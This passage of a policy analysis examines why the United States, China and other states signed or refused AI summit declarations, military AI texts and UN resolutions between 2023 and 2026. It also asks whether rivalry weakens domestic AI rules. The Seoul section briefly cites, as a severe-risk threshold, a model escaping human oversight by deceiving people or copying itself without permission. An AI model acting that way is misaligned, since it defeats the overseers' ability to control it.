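*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives the strongest warning of the five. Its signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and that many of the risks are international and best addressed by governments together. Their commitments are much weaker. They resolve to study the risks jointly and to build "respective risk-based policies", collaborating "as appropriate" and recognising that their approaches may differ. The text offers something to governments that fear over-regulation, by asking countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach, and to developing countries, by mentioning capacity-building. It sets no deadlines, and China, the United States and the United Kingdom could all sign it without changing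 any policy.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met the heads of ten AI companies and also backed collaboration between governments and developers on testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not in this group. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. So even when governments talked most about safety, the practical work on testing took place mostly among the United States and its partners.

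The Seoul ministers' text is the most specific that any of these summits has produced. Australia's Department of Industry published it alongside the leaders' texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe unless reduced. For example, a model could help terrorists or other non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers were not obliged to act, but they set a target date, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

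China attended the Seoul summit and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not on the list of signatories, and the press release gives no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list, so an absence is not necessarily a protest. Still, the Seoul text was the only general one that pointed towards limits on particular capabilities, and the United States signed it while China did not.

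### Paris

France, which chaired the next summit with India, moved the agenda away from safety and replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action". Transformer's *Leaked* reports that the summit's organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The French government wanted investors, and CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, describes a main stage filled with spending plans, including a French commitment of €109 billion, and a contest over who could pay for computing power. Wanting investment gave the government an obvious motive for playing down the dangers of AI, though no French official cited this as the reason for the new agenda.

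The text changed little between drafts. Transformer obtained a version dated 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that EU governments received on 7 February, with a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. The final text is almost identical to both. In the 7 February version, participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, while in the other two they only take note of discussions in other forums. If the Americans asked for changes after January, they did not get any significant ones.

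Their refusal surprised few people. Before the summit, Transformer reported that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made it doubtful that the United States would sign. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, said that signing would not be in the new US administration's interest. He thought the United Kingdom should strongly consider staying out too if the United States did.

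Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech to the summit. CEPA reports that he criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of technology and warned other countries against cooperating with China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes the speech's best-remembered phrase, "hand-wringing about safety". A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

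The speech is good evidence of what the administration believed, but it doesn't identify the sentences the administration could not accept. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, says the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The last two objections match the final statement, which includes a promise to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet" and support for two UN bodies. The first is puzzling because existential risk appears in neither draft, nor in the final statement, which names only risks to "information integrity". The Americans may have been objecting to the passage praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits, or to something said in discussion.

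The British government gave several reasons for not signing. The prime minister's office said it had been unable to agree to every part of the leaders' declaration, The Wire reported. A spokesperson said the text left it unclear how AI governance would work in practice and paid too little attention to national security, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A representative also told the Guardian that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", as quoted by eWeek. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that both countries also declined two companion statements, one on work and one on military AI.

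The complaint about content is fair. The Paris statement does not contain the word "security", and it offers little more on governance than "the need for a global reflection". But Britain may also have wanted to avoid breaking with a new American government, though British officials did not give that as their reason. Bradley had recommended more or less that course, but this does not prove that ministers followed his advice.

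The Americans did not sign the statement because they found it too much like regulation, but others disliked it for different reasons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green disagreed with him about the emphasis and welcomed the move away from existential threats towards more common concerns, though they too thought the summit had missed its chance.

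### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first of the series in a developing country, and by far the largest. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported from New Delhi that the summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as it was a place for diplomacy. He thought much the same had been true of the Paris summit.

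India's declaration covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. Under each, governments recognise that something is important and then "take note of" or "recognize" a related voluntary scheme. One scheme, the Global AI Impact Commons, would collect successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. Another, the Trusted AI Commons, would gather testing tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. CEPA points out that "risk" and "safety" never appear. The terms "governance", "human rights" and "United Nations" are also absent.

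Some of this resulted from bargaining. Negotiators renamed the "AI Safety Commons" the Trusted AI Commons, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The consultancy also noticed that "inclusivity", a main theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the declaration his government sponsored. It thinks outside pressure softened certain provisions but does not say who applied it. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already contains the new name and nearly all of the final wording, so the important concessions came before the delegations arrived.

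The EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support from particular schemes that it thought duplicated the UN's work, according to DGA Group. Dawn reported that experts complained the text was too generic to protect the public.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration on 21 February 2026, although its delegation had not mentioned it on stage the day before. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and advised them against joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration clearly does not sacrifice self-determination, but it seems purely symbolic.

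Kratsios did not explain why Washington signed, so the reasons given are inferences. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is a reasonable reading of the wording, but a government may also sign such a text because it sees no harm in it.

Commercial and diplomatic interests probably mattered too. Kratsios had come to New Delhi to sell American AI. He announced a programme to include partner countries' companies in American export packages, new sources of finance for buyers and a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps, and presented them all as a route to "real AI sovereignty". On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian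 oil. Refusing to sign the host's declaration that week might have strained the new partnership.

China endorsed the declaration from the 2026 summit in India, though it sent almost nobody. Perrigo notes that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year and that India is a strategic adversary of China.

### The two texts compared

Some passages from Paris and New Delhi cover the same ground in noticeably different language.

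| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | "advancing Trust and Safety" | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| **Who should act** | "coordination in international governance" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| **The UN** | "commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" | No mention |
| **Environment** | "sustainable for people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
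| **Markets** | "avoiding market concentration" | "wide-scale diffusion of AI use cases" |
| **National control** | "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies" | "respecting national sovereignty" |

Neither text calls for slower AI development, laboratory inspections or delays to models. The most concrete items in the Paris statement are observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs, and a platform for public-interest AI that its founding members had already launched. Signing the statement would not have reduced the United States' computing power or slowed its AI development.

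Signing the Paris declaration would have associated Washington with several positions that the administration rejects, most clearly on the UN. Its signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. A year later, in the same month that it signed the New Delhi text, the United States voted in the General Assembly against appointing the panel's members. The American decisions look fairly consistent, since the administration will sign on to voluntary cooperation among governments and companies but not to a larger role for the UN.

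### How the three explanations do

The United States changed its decision while its rivalry with China continued, which suggests that the content of a text matters. Yet the New Delhi signature is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. A government could sign a text that requires nothing of it and pleases its host whether it fears losing a race, distrusts China, or is fighting over whose rules prevail. The refusal in Paris is more informative because that text also required little of the United States.

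The belief that the United States is in a race can explain its refusal to sign the Paris statement only if its government also believed that even soft rules are a serious burden. Nothing in the statement would have directly slowed the country down. Vance worried that vague principles would grow into regulations, but that concern applies even more strongly to Seoul, where the United States agreed to help identify thresholds for severe risk. The Biden administration also saw itself as competing with China and had restricted exports of advanced chips to it, yet it evidently did not think that talking about thresholds would make the country lose its lead.

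A lack of trust doesn't explain the U.S. decisions any better. If the United States had been holding back because it feared China would not commit itself, China's signature in Paris should have helped, but it didn't. The United States then changed its decision in New Delhi, although the two countries had set up no inspections in the year before that might have given it more confidence. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because trust matters only when a partner can gain by cheating, and a country can't cheat on a promise to take note of something. Distrust could still be the main obstacle to an agreement with real obligations, which the summits have never offered the two countries.

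The third explanation fits best. It predicts that the United States would refuse a statement that gives the UN a central place and sounds like European regulation, and accept one that relies on industry and encourages countries to adopt technology that American companies sell. It also explains the EU's reservation in New Delhi, where Europeans were defending the UN's work against rival schemes. China's absence from the Seoul list fits too, since safety institutes in the United States and allied countries handled most of the Seoul work, but nobody has confirmed this was the reason.

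However, the United States was mainly resisting Europe and the UN in Paris, although Vance did warn against China. A contest over rules between the two leading AI powers would look different. The administration may also simply have disliked the language. In New Delhi, Kratsios listed "climate or equity" among "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and the Paris statement had "inclusive and sustainable" in its title. A government that campaigns against such words at home might refuse to sign them abroad even if no other country stood to gain influence from them. The available record is not enough to separate these motives, and both probably played a part.

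The British decisions are a problem for all three explanations. Britain signed the New Delhi text, although it was no better by the standards Britain had applied in Paris. It contains even less about governance, and little about security beyond a statement that it is important. Perhaps a text that commits its signatories to so little doesn't need to be clear, or perhaps Britain was staying close to the United States, whose choice it matched on every text in the first table. Four summits are too few to show that Britain habitually follows the United States, especially as Britain hosted one of them and co-chaired another.

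The two summits differed in their hosts as well as their texts. France represented the European approach that Vance had come to attack, while Washington wanted India as a partner. If France had presented the New Delhi text in Paris, the United States might have signed it, or it might still have refused in order to make its point. A better test would be a text with one concrete duty, such as reporting serious incidents, and no reference to the UN, inclusion or the climate. If the United States refused that, the likelier reason would be what it stood to lose by restraining itself. The closest case was the military summit at A Coruña, two weeks before New Delhi, where the United States and China declined a more detailed text. But armed forces have reasons for secrecy that civilian agencies do not.

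### Whether declarations change what anyone does

The clearest results of the summits are new institutions. Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit so that the government could test models itself, as ministers told the UK Parliament. The United States set one up after the summit. In Seoul, governments agreed to launch an international network of these institutes, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The members intended to share information about models' capabilities and risks where appropriate, monitor incidents and develop joint tests.

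These bodies have continued even as the politics that produced them changed. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has dropped "safety" from its name, but Brookings reports that it still convenes the international network. The United States has thus kept up the technical cooperation that earlier summits began, despite refusing to sign in Paris. This may be because staff, budgets and working relationships are harder to drop than a paragraph in a communiqué. It is less clear that the declarations deserve the credit, because Britain announced its institute as part of its own programme for the summit, and the Bletchley text calls only for "relevant public sector capability".

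The International AI Safety Report has lasted too. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a "State of the Science" review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before Seoul and a full one before Paris, and Bengio presented a new edition in New Delhi. Brookings finds the latest edition specific about methods of testing models and about "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. The edition also openly acknowledges gaps in the evidence. The report gives governments the shared account of the risks that Bletchley promised, but they have made little use of it in their joint summit texts, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it.

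The promise with a deadline fared worst. The ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds or plan for developing them, as Transformer pointed out when it published the draft. France had signed the Seoul text, then ran the summit that dropped that text's main item. By then Britain and the United States had both changed governments. Technically nobody broke a commitment, since the ministers had agreed only to work towards proposals, but this careful wording did little to protect the plan once its sponsors had lost interest or office.

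Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East also made promises in Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Leading developers agreed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit describing how they measure the risks of their most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said the companies were to set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. These promises were stronger than those the governments made, and it was unusual for Chinese and American firms to sign the same commitments.

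The summit's effect is difficult to judge. In its press release, the British government asked developers for frameworks "unless they have already done so", which implies that some companies had acted before they were asked. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when a company has a finished model that exceeds its own threshold and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The Seoul text gives governments no power to intervene at that point.

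Later company commitments moved away from AI's dangers. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI, cover sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and making models work better in more languages. Perrigo found that they did not overtly mention the earlier efforts to coordinate governments on AI risk. The Trusted AI Commons, the nearest thing to a safety measure in the governments' declaration, had not yet opened to the public when DGA Group wrote its review at the end of the summit.

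Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, attributed these modest results to where companies develop the most advanced systems. He told Perrigo that they do so in the United States, to a small extent in China, and basically nowhere else. Most of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list therefore have nothing to withhold that would make those two countries negotiate. Their signatures are useful to a host but put little pressure on Washington or Beijing.

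Some people who work on AI safety are already considering forums other than the summits. DGA Group expects much of their effort to shift to bodies such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose board includes the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and to conferences in Singapore and Shanghai that Chinese officials attend.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of CERN, to lead the preparations. Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin announced the plan in New Delhi and said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority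 would bring back a word that the New Delhi declaration left out.

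## Military AI: summits, declarations and UN votes

If states fail to agree on AI rules because they fear their rivals, they should find it hardest to agree on weapons, where holding back alone is riskiest. The military AI summits partly fit this prediction. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text, in 2023, but neither endorsed the third summit's, in February 2026. UN votes fit the prediction less well, since a 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons won about twice as many votes as one on civilian AI.

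### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on military AI. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text, and RSIS reports who endorsed these texts.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, 2023** | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, 2026** | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

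Of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit, 35 signed its declaration on the last day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, still fewer signatories than either earlier text has.

The list is largely European. It includes 22 of the EU's 27 members, along with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are missing. The five absent EU members are Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states. All of these except Slovakia border Russia, but so do Finland and Norway, which both signed, so a wish to keep military options open near a dangerous neighbour does not fully explain who stayed out.

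### What the A Coruña text asks for

The news agency Reuters counted 20 principles in the text. By its own numbering there are 21 recommendations, in four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **General practice** | 5 | Comply with international law; keep people accountable for what AI systems do |
| **National policy** | 9 | Train operators; test systems; define chains of command; appoint a senior official for responsible AI |
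| **Between states** | 3 | Share policies; hold joint exercises; consider crisis communications |
| **Industry and researchers** | 4 | Support research on making AI reliable; improve the design of interfaces |

A careful army would do most of this in its own interest, since it doesn't want weapons that fail or operators who misunderstand them. Only the third group involves showing rivals anything, and its wording lets states decline each request. States would share information on oversight and legal reviews "where consistent with national security" and take any steps to build confidence "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate".

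REAIM warns that methods for ensuring that military AI is reliable may not keep up with fast advances, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence". It also lists loss of control among the risks. But it asks states only to anticipate such advances and sets no limit on building or using them.

The expert commission attached to the summits had wanted more, including a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, but neither is in the text. RSIS thinks states were wary of the resources that new international bodies would need.

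### Reasons for staying out

Several people at the summit told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the war in Ukraine, disputes over regulating large technology companies, and fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Such tensions may have delayed some signatures, but 24 of the United States' 31 NATO allies are now on Spain's list.

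China's official account of the summit gives no reason for its decision. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and for countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", and said China would not engage in an AI arms race. Nothing in the A Coruña text contradicts these positions, so China probably objected to something other than the general idea of responsible use.

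Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered possible reasons. Jin thought China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance while China was still catching up. He thought the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead and write rules with its allies, without China. A Chinese journalist's view is weak evidence of American motives, but it may be a fair guide to how people in Beijing see the dispute.

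Jin also named two obstacles that he thought applied to both countries. The first was that military AI involves closely guarded secrets, which make any rule hard to verify, so each side worries that the other will free ride or cheat. The second was that the text was too general and had too little force to be worth signing.

These objections are hard to reconcile, because a non-binding text can do little to restrict China's development of weapons, and nobody gains much by cheating on it. They are consistent only if governments expect vague principles to become firm rules later. That is possible, and it would give a government reason to contest wording that has no immediate effect.

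### Can a non-binding text create a prisoner's dilemma?

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in choosing between restricting military AI and keeping up with adversaries. Jin used the same phrase. Signing the A Coruña text is a separate choice, because a government can sign it and then change very little.

The earlier payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both press ahead, 5 and 0 if only one does) show how the two choices are related. Suppose that a state that signs will actually hold back with probability *r*, and that a state that does not sign always presses ahead. If *r* is 0, signatures change nothing and there is no dilemma. If *r* is 0.1, the average payoffs are:

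| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 1.29, 1.29 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **A does not sign** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the stakes are tiny. Signing lowers A's payoff by 0.11 if B signs and by 0.1 if B does not. If A gains anything worth more than 0.11 from signing, such as the host's goodwill, it should sign whatever B does. If a firmer text raised *r* to 0.5, signing would lower A's payoff by 0.75 if B signed and by 0.5 if B did not, and goodwill might no longer outweigh the loss.

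A non-binding text can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma, but only to the extent that governments expect to follow it. Differences between governments could make the problem worse. If A expects its courts and parliament to make it comply half the time, while B will ignore the text completely, A loses 0.5 by signing even if B signs too.

The signatures suggest that most governments thought they would give up little militarily by signing. Ukraine signed while at war with Russia, which did not sign. Pakistan signed without India, and South Korea without North Korea. These countries would be among the least likely to sign if doing so meant a serious military sacrifice. Brekelmans may well be right about military AI, but the dilemma he described does not explain why a country would refuse to sign this particular text.

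### The American declaration of 2023

The United States had already asked other countries to accept many of the same practices. At the Hague summit in February 2023, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which was non-binding like the REAIM texts, called for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

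By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China and Russia had not. An early version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage before publishing the final version in November 2023.

The states that endorsed the declaration met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to put it into practice. The initiative seems to have faded since then. The A Coruña text mentions two UN resolutions, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the earlier REAIM documents, but not the American declaration.

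It seems more likely that the United States stayed out of the A Coruña text because its aims for such texts had changed than because the requests were new or too specific. The United States had itself proposed testing, training and legal review in the declaration three years earlier. The A Coruña text goes further on exchanges between states, but those passages have the most exceptions.

### Votes at the UN

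The General Assembly first took up a resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023. In its disarmament committee, 164 states voted for it, including the United States. Russia and India were among the five against, and China was among the eight that abstained. By 2025 the United States had joined Russia in voting no. The size of the majority has hardly changed, with 163 states voting in favour in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban.

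States with nuclear weapons have been more united in resisting limits on those weapons. RSIS reports that when the General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state, including the United States, Russia, China and India, voted against it or abstained. The resolution was not binding, so they were evidently unwilling to endorse even the principle in that form.

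The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the ideas behind REAIM to the General Assembly, where they sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS rejects the suggestion that the UN process explains the thin support at A Coruña, because the same two governments were behind both that process and REAIM.

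Civilian rules do not always get wider support than military ones. On 25 November 2026, another UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. The dispute was over the UN's role in discussing AI, and again had little to do with whether any country would fall behind in an AI race.

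The United States has also opposed arms resolutions that have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms passed by 178 votes to 1, with the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site. The Assembly had adopted the same resolution by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025. The illegal small arms trade has no bearing on the technology race with China, so that race may not explain every American refusal on AI either.

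### Geneva and the word "negotiate"

The longest-running talks on military AI take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. For more than ten years, its members have discussed whether to add a sixth on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

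In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was meant as a first step towards treaty talks. A review conference in November was to decide whether to start them.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

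Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is partisan, but he records the changes of wording in detail. By Thursday, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday, the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", with a presumption that it would end up as a protocol, but that presumption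 was later removed.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

They gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to do so. Members will decide only afterwards whether the result should be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome.

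Two years is a long time for autonomous weapons technology. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals and other private groups. If she is right, an agreement among the great powers would leave much of the danger in place, and delay lets more users acquire the weapons before any rules exist.

### How one state can stop the rest

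The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement by objecting, as ABC News explains in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If each of the 128 members had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one would object.

The consensus rule also weakens the texts that do pass. Suppose diplomats score the possible outcomes from 0, for no agreement, to 10, for a treaty that bans some weapons. Most want an 8 but would take a 2 over nothing. One state would accept a 2 but prefers no agreement to anything stronger. A majority vote could produce an 8, but consensus cannot produce more than a 2. If the majority is willing to settle for that, the reluctant state can wait while the others make all the concessions. Løvold describes the last night in Geneva in roughly this way.

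States accept the rule because it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A treaty that binds only countries without autonomous weapons would not protect many people. Løvold concludes that governments that want rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, when they gave up on this convention and negotiated their own treaty. That treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

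The argument over the word "negotiate" also helps test the three explanations. If the United States and Russia wanted restraint but did not trust each other, they could have used the negotiations to design inspections. Negotiating would not have committed them to anything, since each could have vetoed the final text or refused to ratify it. Their resistance to talks at that stage suggests they did not want a binding agreement on any terms they thought likely.

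The two rivals both resisted a treaty that mainly smaller powers wanted, and were not fighting over whose rules should prevail. Jurist and Løvold single out the United States and Russia in their accounts of the resistance, and neither names China.

Fear of falling behind fits better. But the United States and Russia may also each prefer a world in which everyone can build autonomous weapons to one in which nobody can. Game theorists call this deadlock. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a ban would then not leave both states better off, so neither inspections nor trust would help. A state that expects to make these weapons better than its enemies could easily have this preference, especially if most of the harm falls on civilians elsewhere. Superintelligence is different because a loss of control would threaten the state that built it.

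### Are military rules harder to agree on?

The 2026 New Delhi declaration on civilian AI, which both powers endorsed, lists 92 names, about twice as many as that year's military text from A Coruña. Two years earlier, the military texts had more endorsements. More than 50 states endorsed the one from The Hague and more than 60 the one from Seoul, while the civilian texts from Bletchley and Seoul each had fewer than 30 countries. The civilian summits invited fewer countries at that stage, so the totals are not a fair measure of enthusiasm, but they do show that military texts do not always attract fewer signatories.

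Governments seem less willing to support a text the more it demands. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the A Coruña process, thought some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The record on autonomous weapons supports her, because the subject stays the same while the demands change. A General Assembly resolution won 163 votes, 98 states were willing to consider a binding instrument, and only about a dozen supported Løvold's most ambitious option, a one-year deadline for a protocol. The drop is large, although the three counts come from different settings.

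The demands explain less of the American decision, given what the United States had proposed in 2023. Under President Biden, it endorsed both earlier REAIM texts and voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Under President Trump, it turned against both efforts. Rivalry with China was already intense under Biden, so the change of government better explains the reversal, although a new administration could also have concluded that the race had become more urgent.

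China had already declined the Seoul text in 2024, when the United States signed it, so American politics cannot explain China's choices. China also did not join the American declaration, and its delegation at A Coruña said that the UN should play its "due role" in setting rules. China may prefer forums where it has more influence, or it may want to avoid scrutiny while it catches up. But it abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which counts against a simple version of the first explanation.

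RSIS found no sign after A Coruña that anyone had agreed to host a fourth summit. It suggested that any future meeting should work on carrying out the existing declarations instead of writing new ones. The 45 governments on Spain's list could start testing and reviewing their own systems without waiting for the others, and those with little reason to fear a rival would lose almost nothing by doing so.

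## Whether competition leads governments to loosen their own AI rules

Governments don't need a treaty to regulate AI, because each can start with the companies on its own territory. Many hesitate, and one explanation is that they fear giving rivals an advantage. According to this explanation, governments weaken or delay their domestic AI rules because their rivals have lighter ones, and this leaves them with less to offer in talks with other states.

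Whether the first half of the claim is true depends on two quantities. Let *v* be a country's gain from its rules, minus the cost of complying with them, when other countries have similar rules. Let *L* be what it loses in business or technology if its rivals' rules are lighter. If *v* is negative, the government should drop the rules whatever its rivals do. If *v* is larger than *L*, it should keep them even if no other country has any. Competition is the reason to drop them only when *v* is between 0 and *L*.

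Suppose *v* is 2 and *L* is 3. A country gains 2 from the rules if its rivals have them too, but if it keeps them alone, it ends up 1 worse off than with no rules. An agreement would help, because every country would prefer rules for all to rules for none. If *v* is negative, an agreement would achieve nothing, because the government wouldn't want the rules even if its rivals had them.

### What would count as evidence

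Nobody can observe *v* or *L* directly, but researchers can check the claim's predictions. If the claim is true, a government would loosen its rules after a rival has done so, or at least after noticing that a rival has gained from having fewer. It would relax the rules that slow down companies with foreign competitors and leave the others alone. The best evidence would be an internal document in which officials say they would keep a rule if their rivals adopted it.

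Public statements about a race are weaker evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects many such statements from companies that wanted lighter rules. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Both companies would have benefited from fewer rules even if China had no AI industry.

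A government might also loosen or delay its rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. The rules may cost more than it expected, or companies may be unable to comply because officials have not finished the technical standards. If unfinished standards are the reason, the delay should end once officials finish them.

Pressure from a foreign government is also different from competition. If Europe loosens its technology laws because Washington threatens it, the cause is a dispute over whose rules prevail. Without the threat, Europe might have been willing to keep its laws and accept the commercial cost.

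### National strategies and their rivals

Most large economies now have a national innovation strategy, which is a government plan to build up the country's own AI industry through investment, procurement, trade policy and regulation. The sums committed to these strategies vary greatly and are not comparable, because some are public money and others are pledges from private investors.

| | Main figures | Reference to rivals or a race |
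|---|---|---|
| **United States**, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Over 90 federal actions | "a race to achieve global dominance" |
| **United Kingdom**, AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | 50 recommendations; 20 times more public computing power by 2030; £14 billion from three companies | Prime Minister Keir Starmer spoke of winning "the global race" |
| **France**, Paris summit, February 2025 | €109 billion in pledges, largely private and foreign | President Emmanuel Macron compared the sum to Stargate, an American data-centre project |
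| **India**, New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to its IT minister | None in the summit's declaration |
| **China**, AI+ Initiative and state fund, 2025 | A fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion); AI agents and devices in over 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | President Xi Jinping has told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies |

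The American plan has the most explicit race language. Its introduction compares the contest to the space race, which "we won", as The Hill reported. The White House's page on the *AI Action Plan* predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. White House officials named China as the competitor, according to Good Morning America (2025).

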